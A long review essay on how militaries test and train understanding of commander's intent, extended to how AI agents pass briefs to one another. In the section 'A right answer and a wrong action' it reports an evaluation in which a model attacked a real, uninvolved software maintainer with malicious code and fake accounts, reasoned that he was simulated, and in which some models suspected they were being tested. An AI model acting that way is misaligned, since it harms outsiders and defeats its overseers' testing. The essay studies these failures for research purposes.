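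Murphy had too few participants for statistical analysis and discussed the patterns instead. Some commanders and their teams ranked the reactions very consistently. For one event, however, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another but not with their superior.

A researcher who averages the correlations across the whole group could easily miss that pattern. If all three captains had handed in Cole's list, each would have a correlation of 1 with the other two and 0.2 with the colonel. The average over all six pairs would be 0.6, which looks like fairly good common intent. With ten captains, 45 of the 55 pairs would consist only of captains, and the average would rise to 0.85, although none of them understood the colonel any better. Researchers should therefore report agreement with the commander separately from agreement among subordinates.

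Agreement can mislead the officers too. A captain who is unsure of an order may find it easier to ask the captain next to him than the colonel, and if both have misread it in the same way, the answer will confirm his mistake. The companies may then coordinate smoothly toward the wrong aim, and the colonel will hear no disagreement that might warn him.

Agreement among subordinates can help locate the problem. When three officers read an order separately and reach the same conclusion, but not the commander's, they may well have read it correctly, and he may have left out something he took for granted. If each had disagreed with him in a different way, a vague order would be a more likely cause. Giving the order to officers from another brigade could test whether the order is at fault. If they produced the same ranking as the three subordinates, the commander should rewrite it. If they produced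 the commander's ranking, something in the three officers' shared experience had probably misled them.

Murphy's instructions leave some doubt about what the rankings measured. He told participants to consider their commander's intent and rank the reactions from "most to least likely to occur". Stewart assumes that Murphy wanted to know how well each reaction suited the intent, which is probably right, but some participants may have taken the words literally. A captain might know that the colonel would prefer artillery and still rank it low because he expected the guns to be in use elsewhere. His ranking would then differ from the colonel's because they disagreed about whether artillery would be available.

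### Asking the commander to read the orders

Stewart describes a 2007 paper in which the British researchers Geoffrey Hone, Ian Whitworth and Andy Farmilo suggest that a senior commander assess orders written one or two levels down by answering one question: "Do these orders use the available forces to best serve my intent?" A brigade commander, for example, would read the orders of his battle group and company commanders.

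Stewart points out that this question does not require subordinates to find a particular solution. Baker's plan to block the river road could pass if the colonel thought it would keep the bridge open. But the word "best" makes the standard stricter than it seems, because a commander who already has a plan in mind may find it hard to say that a different one makes the best use of his forces. Asking "Would these orders achieve my intent with acceptable losses?" would more clearly separate whether the orders would work from whether they are the best ones.

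Whitworth and Hone (2007) used a different wording in *Assessing the transmission of Commander's Intent*: "How well did these orders convey your intent?" The commander marks a point on a line from "minimally" to "totally". The line has no visible divisions, but the software converts the mark to a number on a 100-point scale.

An order could do well on one question and badly on the other. If Captain Adams copied the colonel's intent statement into her own order and then told her platoons to dig in and hold fire, she would have conveyed the intent very well but used her forces badly. Another captain might write an excellent plan for protecting the bridge without telling his lieutenants why it mattered, and his order would serve the intent only until something went wrong.

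Whitworth and Hone also wanted eight to ten detailed questions that would work for any order, covering matters such as urgency, timing, locations, clear boundaries between units and the use of equipment. In their planned experiment, a commander in an exercise would give every order an overall rating and then answer the questions. The researchers would check the answers by correlating them with the overall rating.

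That check could show which details mattered to the commander, but not whether he was right. The same person would rate the same orders twice in one sitting, so an order that annoyed him might get low marks for everything. Independent evidence would have to come from a source such as the units' performance in the exercise.

By 2007 the researchers had tested the principle of the rating tool, but they wrote that the concept still needed a test "in a genuine command situation". In his review the following year, Stewart also called the method untested. The method is therefore a proposal and provides no evidence about how well subordinates understand intent.

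Armies already check subordinates' understanding in a similar way, but without a score. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on commanding soldiers and machines together, describes the confirmation briefing, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent and explain how they plan to carry out their tasks. The commander can then correct any misunderstandings before the operation starts. The paper treats a correct restatement as a sign that subordinates have understood their orders, but an officer can restate an order correctly without understanding it. Subordinates' plans are better evidence, because they have to use the intent to make them.

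A good plan may not show how its author will act if the plan fails. Shattuck's battalion commanders heard their subordinates' plans in advance but later rejected 15 of the 32 responses. Nobody scored the plans, so we don't know how good they were, but the result is a reason to doubt that approving subordinates' orders is enough to show that they understand the commander's intent.

### What each method would miss

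Order-reading would test whether a captain can think of a good response himself, whereas ranking only requires him to recognise one. A captain who would never have thought of artillery may put it first when he sees it on a list. The Canadian platoon in Rwanda succeeded by inventing a pattern of patrols that a researcher would probably not have listed. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking officers for their own response before showing them the options.

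Reading orders from two levels could also show where the intent was lost. Colonel Horn, for instance, could have read the company commander's order as well as the platoon commander's three-line version, though he would still have missed anything the commanders explained only aloud.

A written order is often the work of several people, so a capable operations officer can produce a sound order for a battle group commander who has barely understood the intent. The senior commander who judges the orders may also be more generous to officers he trusts, so researchers should remove names where they can. Ranking avoids both problems because each officer answers alone and the same formula scores everyone.

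The bigger difference is when the two methods test understanding. The colonel would see from a captain's orders whether he had misunderstood the purpose from the start, early enough to correct him. But the orders would not show whether a captain with a good plan knew what to give up when he could no longer follow it. Ranking options can test this directly if the researcher chooses events that force a choice between things the commander values, such as the hill and the bridge.

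## Attempts to improve understanding, and which elements helped

A commander whose subordinates misread his intent can write a better statement or train them to understand him. Researchers have rarely tested whether a better statement helps. Winner's group did so by comparing values with preferred actions. Hayne, Troup and Li (2013) gave teams in a video game one of two intent statements in *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams*.

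Only one of the two statements contained what the researchers call an "authoritative expression" of the goal. They expected players to remember this version better, which would give team members more similar ideas of the task and help them coordinate and perform better. Teams given the authoritative statement did statistically significantly better on measures of team process, which concern how members work together. The abstract doesn't quote the statements or give the size of the improvement, and even a small difference can be statistically significant if enough teams take part.

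The colonel could make his goal more authoritative by changing "I would like the bridge open at dawn" to "The bridge will be open at dawn". The captains might then take the goal more seriously, though the change would add no information to Klein's seven slots. But the experiment may have compared a statement that set a clear goal with one that didn't, rather than two tones. If so, the result would support stating an objective, whatever the tone.

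Better teamwork also doesn't show that the players understood their commander. The three Australian subordinates in Murphy's study, who agreed with one another but not with their superior, might have worked together very well. Researchers could test whether players remembered the goal by asking them to write it down at the end of the game, but to test understanding they would need an event that the statement did not cover.

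### An hour of "what if"

In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) tried to teach subordinates how their leader thinks, rather than change the intent statement. US Army company commanders already did this informally by posing made-up situations during quiet periods in the field. The researchers turned this habit into a procedure that fits on a folding waterproof card. The commander describes a situation, changes it with a "what if" question and asks a subordinate what he would do and why. They then discuss whether the answer fits the commander's intent. The card includes an instruction to take one question at a time, because many of the commanders interviewed asked several in a row without discussing the reasons behind any answer.

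The sample scenario is about a personal matter rather than tactics. The commander's intent is "Mission first. People always." A soldier on leave has seen a comrade's wife flirting with several men in a bar, and he asks the commander whether to tell the comrade, whose marriage is already in trouble. Subordinates also consider what to do if the comrade is about to go on leave himself. No operation order would cover this, so they have to work out what the commander values. In Pigeau and McCann's terms, the exercise teaches implicit intent.

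The trial involved 166 soldiers in 49 teams of three to five. Some teams came from real companies. In the others, the researchers randomly grouped captains on a course under a randomly chosen "company commander". Everyone spent about 25 minutes learning the procedure and then filled in a questionnaire. The leaders then ran one tactical and one social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes, and everyone answered the questionnaire again.

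One part of it measured how closely subordinates' answers matched their leader's. This agreement rose significantly, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. The 70 percent probably covers only the subordinates, because the statistics reported with it fit a sample of about 117, which is 166 minus the 49 leaders. On average, they rated how much they had learned at a modest 3.48 out of 5. The researchers noticed that some leaders ran the discussion much better than others.

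Orvis and colleagues conclude that the procedure increases shared understanding of intent, but their study had no control group, and several other things could have raised the scores.

Many of the captains had been assigned a leader minutes earlier, so almost any hour of conversation would have taught them something about him, with or without "what if" questions. Separate results for the real companies would be more informative, but the paper combines them with those for the newly formed teams.

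The leaders may also have changed their answers. Suppose the questionnaire asks, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether an officer should leave his post to help a neighbouring company. Before the discussion the leader answers 5 and his lieutenant answers 3, and afterwards both answer 4. They now agree completely, but half of the change came from the leader. Such a compromise might help them work together, but it is not the same as the lieutenant learning what his leader wanted.

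Any enjoyable activity of the same length could have had a similar effect. The teams' social cohesion and commitment to the task also rose. If participants gave more 4s and 5s because they felt more positive, their answers would have become more alike without anyone learning anything about the leader. They also knew that the session was meant to validate a training tool, which may have encouraged them to report that it worked.

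The researchers could check some of this with their existing data by comparing each subordinate's answers with those of another team's leader. If agreement with that other leader rose as much as agreement with the subordinate's own leader, the discussion had taught subordinates little about their own leader in particular.

Even a real gain may not have lasted, because the second questionnaire came straight after the discussion. The researchers also created the agreement measure for this study, so nobody knows whether people who score well on it make better decisions when a plan fails.

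### Training with recorded answers

Shattuck proposed turning his test into training for battalions and brigades. The executive officer, the unit's second-in-command, takes the researchers' place and writes three to five reports of unforeseen events. The commander and his subordinates each record their reasoning on video. The commander and each subordinate then watch both recordings together, with the executive officer as moderator.

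The moderator has to bring out differences in how the commander and subordinate reasoned, not just compare the actions they chose. If the colonel watched Captain Cole's recording, he would hear that Cole had stayed on the hill for the wrong reason. Cole might then point out that the order never mentioned the village.

Shattuck predicted that the method would "dramatically improve" how units handle intent if they had a healthy command climate. He based this on the reports of all four battalion commanders in his study, who found the exercise worthwhile and said they had learned a great deal. He did not retest the company commanders to see whether they matched the intent more often. Murphy thought his ranking test could also support training. Stewart, in his chapter for Stouffer and Farley, finds both ideas plausible but notes that good training needs more than a good test. Without new instruction,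 trainees would have to rely on what earlier courses had taught them.

An evaluation of Shattuck's method would have to be large. If the training raised the share of matches from 34 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 54 independent episodes with training and 54 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. If each battalion supplied eight episodes, and episodes from the same battalion had a correlation of 0.2, they would need 2.4 times as many episodes, or about 16 battalions in each group. They could use fewer battalions by testing each one twice and training only half of them between the two tests.

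### The British training software

Molloy and her colleagues, who had surveyed British officers about the contents of intent statements, also built a prototype called the Commander's Intent Training Tool (ComITT). They thought British officers lacked structured training in interpreting, writing and passing on intent.

In Stouffer and Farley's collection, Stewart describes a training session. Up to four trainees sit at computers in a classroom and receive an order from a higher headquarters. Each uses a text template and a map to write an order for the level below. They answer a set of questions, receive a situation update and can then revise their orders. Afterward they answer a similar set of questions, including what their top three priorities are according to the commander's intent statement and how far the update has changed their interpretation of it.

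The software collects the answers on one screen for the trainer, who uses them to lead a discussion. It cannot compare a trainee's orders before and after the update or check the answers against a set solution, so the feedback depends on the trainer's judgement.

Some of the questions would be poor measures of understanding, because trainees rate their own understanding of the intent and their confidence that their teammates interpreted it the same way. In the multinational experiment of 2004, the staff who understood least were as confident as everyone else. The question about priorities is more promising, because whoever wrote the higher order could list their own three priorities and the trainer could count how many of them each trainee had named.

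The evidence for ComITT consists of user feedback from a workshop, an exercise and a demonstration at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst. Molloy reported that even the prototype seemed to give trainees a valuable experience. Nobody appears to have compared officers who used it with officers who didn't. Stewart nevertheless thought training, perhaps more than technology, was the most promising way to improve common intent.

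ComITT and the "what if" discussions teach different things. A trainee who reads an invented order in a classroom can learn to look for the purpose and notice ambiguities, which should help under any commander. An hour of "what if" discussion with his own colonel might teach him what that colonel leaves unsaid, which the classroom exercise cannot. A trial could give some officers one kind of training and some the other, then test both groups on orders from their own commander and from a stranger.

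### Experiments since 2020

Later experiments have better controls but are only loosely related to military intent. In *Leader Communication Techniques*, Utzinger, Heimann and colleagues (2025) assigned 368 Swiss recruits to one of three versions of a fictitious lieutenant's speeches. He spoke about tidy rooms, marching drills and staying on to train as a leader. In one version he mainly explained, asked questions and expressed moral conviction. In another he praised the recruits and agreed with them, and in the third he set goals and gave precise instructions.

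The researchers expected the explanations to improve understanding of the task but found few differences between the groups. The differences they single out are that the lieutenant who gave praise seemed warmer and more charismatic. If the groups were equal in size, comparing any two would usually have detected a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. Explanation is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit in this setting, but the study could have missed a small one.

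The speeches may also have been too similar. In a first pilot study, soldiers read the explanatory speech about tidy rooms and rated how strongly they noticed each style, from 1 to 7. Explanation averaged 5.38, and goals and instructions averaged 5.29. After the researchers rewrote the speeches, a second group mostly noticed the intended differences. In the reported results for tidy rooms and marching drills, the only exception was the speech that set goals for the drills, which still seemed to contain about as much explanation as instruction.

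Utzinger and colleagues did not test intent statements, and the recruits did not face a failed plan. A soldier can tidy a room well without knowing why it matters. The colonel chose to attack at night because the slope has no cover. Knowing that reason becomes useful only when something changes, such as a fog that would hide the company in daylight.

*A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2022) tested comprehension more directly, using the board game Risk. Players placed troops and recorded the goals and constraints behind their choices. They rated six goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, from −100 to 100, and chose up to eight constraints, such as having troops on a particular continent. Then they described their strategy in ordinary language. Another 114 people read some of the descriptions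 and tried to work out the goals and constraints.

On average, the readers got 1.87 of the six goals and 4.28 of the eight constraints right. The researchers sorted goal ratings into five equal bands for their computer model. If they scored the readers the same way, random guessing would have produced 1.2 correct goals, so the readers had learned only a little about the goals.

Readers recovered 54 percent of the constraints and only 31 percent of the goals. The two scores measure different things, so the gap may not mean that constraints are easier to convey. A reader who saw that a player wanted battles could still choose the wrong band on the scale, and Tambwekar and colleagues point out that people may use such a scale differently. Many strategies probably had fewer than eight constraints, so readers may have earned credit for correctly leaving a space blank. The players had filled in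 the form before they wrote their descriptions, which may have led them to repeat its wording. Most importantly, nobody removed the constraints from some descriptions to see whether readers made worse decisions without them.

*Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) used the same game to study the commander's side. Eighteen people described their intent to a program and rated how well its plans followed that intent. The program either followed the stated strategy, tried only to win, or deliberately worked against the player. The study tested whether people noticed when a system followed their intent, so it provides no evidence about which parts of an intent statement help a subordinate.

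### What the case for each element rests on

None of these studies isolated the effect of a single element on how well subordinates understood their commander. Winner's experiment came closest, but it replaced preferred actions with values, so it cannot show whether adding the values or removing the actions made the difference. Every statement used in Shattuck's test included a method, so the test cannot show whether including one helped.

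Doctrine does not settle the question of method either. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Australia's 2024 doctrine defines intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". The same doctrine also follows the principle "what not how". These are compatible only if the method stays broad, and officers may disagree about how broad it should be.

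Asking subordinates what they want in an order would not establish which elements help them. Stewart observes that soldiers tend to expect and prefer detailed direction, especially when the risks are high, unless their training has taught them otherwise. They might rate a detailed method as the most helpful part of an order and still do worse with it when the plan fails.

Some elements may also convey the same information. A contributor to Wavell Room complained that the outcome and the end state in British statements "routinely say the same thing". If so, an experimenter could remove each one separately, find no loss of understanding, and wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

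A single experiment could test each element's effect. Six elements, each present or absent, make 64 possible statements of intent. Researchers could choose 16 of them so that each element appears in half and its effect can be separated from the interaction between any two elements. Each officer would read one version and respond to one unforeseen event. Every response would provide evidence about all six elements, so about 190 officers in total would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an element that raised the share of acceptable responses from 40 to 60 percent.

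Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for each element looks like this:

| Element | What the case rests on | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Opinion | Officers' ratings, and Ryan's argument about plans that no longer apply. |
| End state | Opinion | Officers' ratings, which put it at or near the top. |
| Method | Opinion in favour; a pattern and a related experiment against | Australian doctrine includes it. Shattuck's results and Winner's comparison count against very specific methods. |
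| Rationale | Opinion | Australian officers rated it low. The Swiss experiment found no clear benefit from explanation, but it did not test intent statements. |
| Constraints | Opinion | Officers rated them low. Readers in the Risk study recovered about half of them, which does not show that stating them improved decisions. |
| Anti-goals | A pattern in one study | In 2004, staff close to the general were better at rejecting false statements about his intent, but nobody tested whether writing down anti-goals would help others. |

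## What these tests can measure when AI agents pass instructions to one another

AI agents built on language models now hand work to one another in something like a chain of command. One agent, the sender, splits a user's request into parts and writes a brief for each. Another, the receiver, reads its brief, does the work and returns a result. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on one such system, notes that the quality of the instructions depends on whatever the sender happens to write.

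A language model can draw on its training and on its context window, which is the text it can read at one time. The receiver starts with a fresh window, so it usually can't see the user's request, the documents the sender has read or the approaches that have already failed, unless the sender puts them in the brief. Designers keep the windows separate on purpose, because the sender's would soon be cluttered if it had to read every step of every receiver's work. A receiver that gets a poor brief has only its general knowledge to fall back on, while a captain who gets a poor order still knows his colonel, the terrain and the reason for the war.

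Some designers give senders guidance that resembles doctrine on intent statements. *SearchSwarm* (2026) has the sender write as if to a new colleague, explaining why the subtask matters, what is already known and what has been ruled out. A prompt in *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation, calls for the motivation, background, constraints and acceptance criteria. Most of these items roughly correspond to Klein's purpose, rationale, constraints and objective, but neither list includes anti-goals.

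*Use and Disuse* (2026) applies a similar idea to the notes an agent keeps for itself. Each note records a purpose, the reason for it and the condition that would complete it, but not the actions taken. If an attempt fails, the agent keeps the purpose and looks for another way to achieve it. Shattuck wanted intent statements to separate purpose from method in the same way.

All of this is design advice. Nobody appears to have tested whether stating the purpose in a brief helps the receiving agent when its instructions stop working.

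### What gets lost in the brief

Researchers have measured simpler losses. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four language models look up facts such as the publication years of books and the ages of Nobel laureates. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web. In another, a sender without web access had to pass the questions to receivers that had it. The sender and receivers were copies of the same model.

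The single agent and the delegating agents both averaged 77 percent accuracy when the facts were old enough to be in the models' training data. For newer facts, the single agent averaged 75 percent and the delegating agents 66 percent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89 to 35 percent on recent economic growth rates.

Senders often added wrong details to their briefs. One had to find the release year of a book called *The Calamity Club* and asked its receiver about a film of that name. The receiver could not know that "film" was a guess. In another case, a receiver could not open a web page and didn't report it, so the sender kept making requests that failed for the same reason. One sender rejected a correct answer because it remembered a different year. The four models date from 2025, and newer ones may write better briefs.

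In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build software agents, one sender had the exact name of the field in which a program would receive its documents but left it out of the brief. The receiver guessed other names, and the finished program never got the contract it was supposed to review.

The benchmark sorts such failures into three kinds. The sender may never have obtained the information, may have had it but not passed it on, or may have passed it on to a receiver that still made the mistake. Shattuck's four steps don't cover the first kind, because they begin with a commander who already knows what he wants. An AI sender has to find out what its user wants, so it can misunderstand the intent before it writes any instructions.

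A sender may also not yet know what is worth passing on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared a single agent that played eight lives of a game and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and inherited only a 300-character note. All six models learned less in the chain, which lost between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent gained from its history. Neither telling the writers what to put in the note nor using a stronger model helped. But when each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, it did as well as the single agent.

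Some of the game's rules became visible only over several lives, so no single writer had seen enough to state them. Commanders have a similar problem because they can't know which surprise their subordinates will face.

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their data covered 1,642 recorded runs, and the types form three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents and weak checking of results. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their view that better models will not be enough, because even capable people fail in a badly structured organisation. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents, ignoring explicit instructions had a prevalence of 11.8 percent and failing to ask for clarification 6.8 percent.

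In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, 13.0 percent of reports involved an agent that violated an instruction. Only 0.5 percent involved an agent that failed to adapt when circumstances changed, which is the failure an intent statement is supposed to prevent. Agents may adapt well, or users may step in before the plan fails or describe a failure to adapt as something else. Complaint counts can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many of the tasks called for adaptation.

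### Shattuck's test for two agents

A direct test of whether an agent understands intent would have to create a situation in which the brief fails. Holder's review of what intent could mean between soldiers and robots describes seven types of behaviour in rough order of difficulty. In the first, a robot carries an object from one point to another and chooses only its path. In the fourth, it turns a goal such as "search these buildings for threats" into specific actions. In the fifth, it changes its assignment when the situation changes, and in the seventh it works from a mission-level goal with little human input. Holder argues that only the fourth type and above test intent, because the lower ones leave too little to interpret. By this standard, looking up a publication year does not test intent, since the receiver can do it without knowing why anyone wants the answer.

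Shattuck's procedure would need few changes for AI agents:

1. The researcher gives the sender a user's full request, and the sender writes a brief.
2. The researcher writes an event that blocks the method in the brief but leaves the user's purpose within reach.
3. A copy of the sender, with everything the sender knows, reads about the event and records what it expects the receiver to do. It does this before the receiver starts.
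4. The receiver works from the brief in a simulated computer system, runs into the event and acts.
5. One judge decides whether the receiver did what the sender expected.
6. Another judge, who has the user's full request but not the sender's expected response, decides whether the action was within the intent.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to move the customer records to a new server over the weekend so that the warehouse can ship Monday's orders. This agent, the sender, gives a second agent, the receiver, the brief "Copy all customer records to the new server with the sync tool. The warehouse needs them to ship Monday's orders." The receiver then finds that the new server has room for only half the records. The sender expects the receiver to copy the records for Monday's orders first.

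| What the receiver does | Same action | Within the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the records for Monday's orders first and reports that the rest are missing | Yes | Yes |
| Puts Monday's addresses in a file the warehouse can already open, and reports the problem | No | Yes |
| Deletes the shop's old backups to make room | No | No |
| Runs the sync tool again and again | No | No |

The receiver in the second row is in Captain Baker's position, and only the second score gives it credit.

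The two scores can also differ the other way. If the sender had expected the receiver to delete the backups, a receiver that deleted them would have matched the sender's expectation but harmed the user. The second judge therefore needs the user's request as well as the brief. In Shattuck's test, the battalion commander was the authority on his own intent, but an AI sender is more like an officer in the middle of the chain of command, who may have misread the order from above.

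Shattuck's other kind of event is a mission that goes easily. In this case, the receiver might find the records already on the new server but a year out of date. It could report success if it had only the task to go on, but if it had understood the purpose, it would notice that the warehouse is about to ship to old addresses.

The researcher should record what the receiver did at each step as well as the outcome. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) has useful labels for what agents do when their usual method stops working, which distinguish repeating the failed method, changing the method while keeping to the task, and passing the visible checks while violating the task. When an agent's written reasoning and its actions disagree, the label is based on the actions.

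Like Captain Cole, the receiver could do the right thing for the wrong reason, for instance by copying Monday's orders first only because they were at the top of the list. With an agent, the researcher can check this without relying on its explanation. She can move those orders to the bottom, run the test again and see whether the agent still copies them first.

She can also measure how predictable the sender is. If 16 of 20 copies of the sender choose the same response after reading about the event, even a receiver with all of the sender's knowledge would match that response only about 80 percent of the time.

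To learn what the brief contributes, the researcher would compare several versions of it on the same tasks. One group of receivers would get only the task, a second would also get the purpose, and a third would get an added anti-goal such as "We must not end up without a backup". A fourth group would get everything the sender had. The gap between the first and fourth groups' results would show how much a better brief could help. If the two groups did equally well, the task would be a poor test of communication, because receivers could work out the intent by themselves.

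True-or-false probes and rankings would help explain the failures. After reading the brief, a copy of the receiver could judge statements such as "If not everything fits, the owner would put Monday's orders first" and "The owner would accept losing the old backups." Another copy could rank the four responses in the table, and the researcher would correlate its ranking with the sender's. The receiver that does the work never sees these questions, so they can't affect what it does, whereas an officer who has just judged a statement about the village may act differently because of it.

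Suppose a receiver deletes the backups. If its copy accepted the false statement about them, the researcher would check whether anything in the brief ruled that statement out. If nothing in the brief did, the sender left too much unsaid. If the copy rejected the statement, the receiver had the information but didn't act on it.

### A right answer and a wrong action

This last kind of failure has already happened in a serious case. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attacked someone uninvolved in the test. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

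Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident by changing the model's summaries of its own work. An agent writes such a summary when its context window fills up during a long task, then continues from it, in effect briefing itself. Mythos 5 had passed its mistake along by describing real people in its summaries with words such as "persona" and "sim". The investigators made this wording neutral, then added as many as 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

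With each edited summary, they had the model continue its task with simulated tools in some runs, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. When asked, the model with about four additions in its summary answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued its task, even with all 16 additions, it went on with the attack or preparations for one in all 25 runs (95 percent interval, 87 to 100 percent).

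Mythos 5 would therefore have done well on probe statements about harm while causing it. Captain Adams had the same problem. Most of the other models in this experiment also attacked in conditions where they said attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, though. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

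The question "Would this harm a real person?" may itself explain part of the difference, because it raises a point that may not come up in the model's reasoning during a task. Of the runs in which a model attacked, between 11 and 57 percent, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The investigators suspect a worse problem in Mythos 5, motivated reasoning. It often argued that the maintainer was simulated, using evidence that fitted a real person equally well, and its bad arguments always favoured continuing. They think training that rewards finished tasks may be the cause, but they had no access to the training details.

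The investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 pieces of information, and attacks fell from 25 of 25 runs to 3 of 25. Without that section, the model had attacked every time, even though it could have worked out the limit from the facts in the summary. The three remaining attacks are worrying, but the drop is some of the best evidence available that an explicit limit in a handover changes what the reader does.

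This doesn't show that anti-goals work in general. The new section prohibited the exact action the model was about to take, which the investigators knew because they had seen the incident. A sender writing in advance would have to use something broader, such as "Nobody outside the exercise may come to harm". The investigators could use the same summaries to test whether a broader anti-goal stops an attack the sender has not foreseen.

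Another weakness of simulated tests is that the model may notice the simulation. In a wider set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in 32 percent. But in 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tools were returning invented results, so it may behave differently when it believes the results are real. Newer Anthropic models rarely or never attacked, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement this explains. A test with a blocked server and a shop would need to be realistic enough that the receiver has no obvious reason to doubt it. The researcher should also report how often the receiver's reasoning mentions a test.

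### What happens over several links

AI agents, like armies, often delegate in chains. If each link in a chain succeeded 53 percent of the time, the rate at which Shattuck's battalion commanders accepted responses, two links would succeed 28 percent of the time (0.53²) and three links 15 percent (0.53³). With the stricter figure of 34 percent, the results would be 12 and 4 percent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula for AI agents. If each link loses 3 percent of the user's intent, a figure assumed for illustration, a chain of five links loses 14.1 percent and a chain of ten loses 26.3 percent.

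Neither calculation is a forecast. The 53 percent is uncertain, and multiplying it over three links increases the relative uncertainty, turning an interval of 36 to 69 percent into one of 5 to 33 percent. Shattuck also measured whether officers acted as their commander expected, not whether they could pass his intent on. An officer might respond poorly to a surprise and still have written his lieutenants a good order.

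The formula also assumes that every link is equally likely to fail. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested chains of six agents. Each agent received a message containing twelve invented facts, such as names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions, and rewrote the whole message for the next agent. With a strong model, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived all six links in each of the five message formats. Most of the loss happened when the first agent put the facts into the required format.

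In the worst of those formats, 97.3 percent of the facts remained after the first link and about 97 percent remained at the end. If every link had lost the same share as the first, only 85 percent would have remained. The difference was larger with a small, weak model. In one format, it kept 80 percent of the facts at the first link and about 75 percent after six, whereas losing the same share at every link would have left 26 percent.

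Accuracy can also fall faster along a chain than the formula predicts. Zeng cites a study in which it fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages. If 90.7 percent is the accuracy after one stage, losing the same proportion at each stage would have left 61 percent. Zeng attributes the steeper fall to agents in such chains having to transform the content, whereas his only had to copy it. This fits the findings of *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), in which 19 models carried out long series of edits on documents from 52 professional fields. Even the best of them had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content by the end. An officer who turns a brigade order into a company order also transforms it, so Zeng's reassuring result may not apply to intent.

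Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short texts out of English and back 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that had received compensation for colliding with a rock. In the chain with the most languages, the score for factual accuracy fell from 1 to 0.054 in ten rounds, and only to 0.04 by the hundredth. Most of the damage came early, as in Zeng's chains, but the translation chains lost far more. Stricter instructions to preserve the meaning reduced the damage.

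The formula also assumes that the links fail independently. Suppose half of an army's orders are clear, with a 78 percent success rate at every link, and half are unclear, with a rate of 28 percent. The average is still 53 percent, but an order now gets through three links 25 percent of the time rather than 15. If every order that got through one link got through them all, the whole chain would succeed 53 percent of the time. Copies of one model are likely to misunderstand the same wording, so their errors are probably far from independent, and a chain of them would fail less often than the formula predicts.

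The third assumption is that nobody corrects an earlier mistake. Zeng tested this by replacing a person's name with a wrong one halfway along the chain. The wrong name was still there at the end of 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. This was close to inevitable, because nothing else in the message showed the right name.

A mistake about purpose may be easier to notice. If the colonel's order reaches a lieutenant as "hold the hill and let the convoy be destroyed", a sensible lieutenant will suspect an error. Suppose each new reader corrected one inherited mistake in five. A chain of two links would then succeed 37 percent of the time, and a chain of three 32 percent, more than double the three-link rate without correction.

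### What carries over from officers

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that agent teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, though some failures may be more common among agents. The idea behind Shattuck's test applies well to agents, because a brief, like an order, leaves things out and may stop fitting the situation, but the explanations for a bad result apply less well.

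Holder asked how much implicit intent a machine could learn from reading doctrine rather than living within it, and in 2017 expected that robots would need explicit rules for most of that intent. Language models have since learned a great deal about people's usual wants from text. An agent receiving instructions can probably infer that a shop values its backups, but someone has to tell it if a particular owner has a second copy elsewhere and would gladly delete the first.

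In the study by Stojanovska and colleagues, the senders and receivers were copies of one model, with more training in common than any two officers, but they still misled each other because they had different information. So a sender should not assume that a brief it finds clear will be clear to its copy. Agreement between copies is also weak evidence that they are right, because copies of a receiver could easily agree with one another and not with the sender, as Murphy's three subordinates did.

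The clearest advantage of using agents is that a researcher can run the same event a thousand times without tiring anyone, and none of the receivers will remember the last run. She could also test all 64 combinations of the six elements of an intent statement. The results would apply to the models she tested, and officers might need something different.

But repeating a task adds less information than adding a new one. Suppose she runs 100 tasks ten times each, and runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula used for Shattuck's battalions, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 182 independent ones. More repetitions could never raise that number above 200, so she would learn more from writing another hundred tasks.

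Access to the original text could remove much of the problem. Officers can't read everything their commander has read, but an AI agent can often easily get the user's whole request. In the game with eight lives, the complete record removed the loss. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which three agents turned a technical report into advertising copy and the meaning drifted. The paper suggests this may have happened because the later agents never saw the report. But more text can also make the important part harder to find, so a researcher should compare the full record with a good brief.

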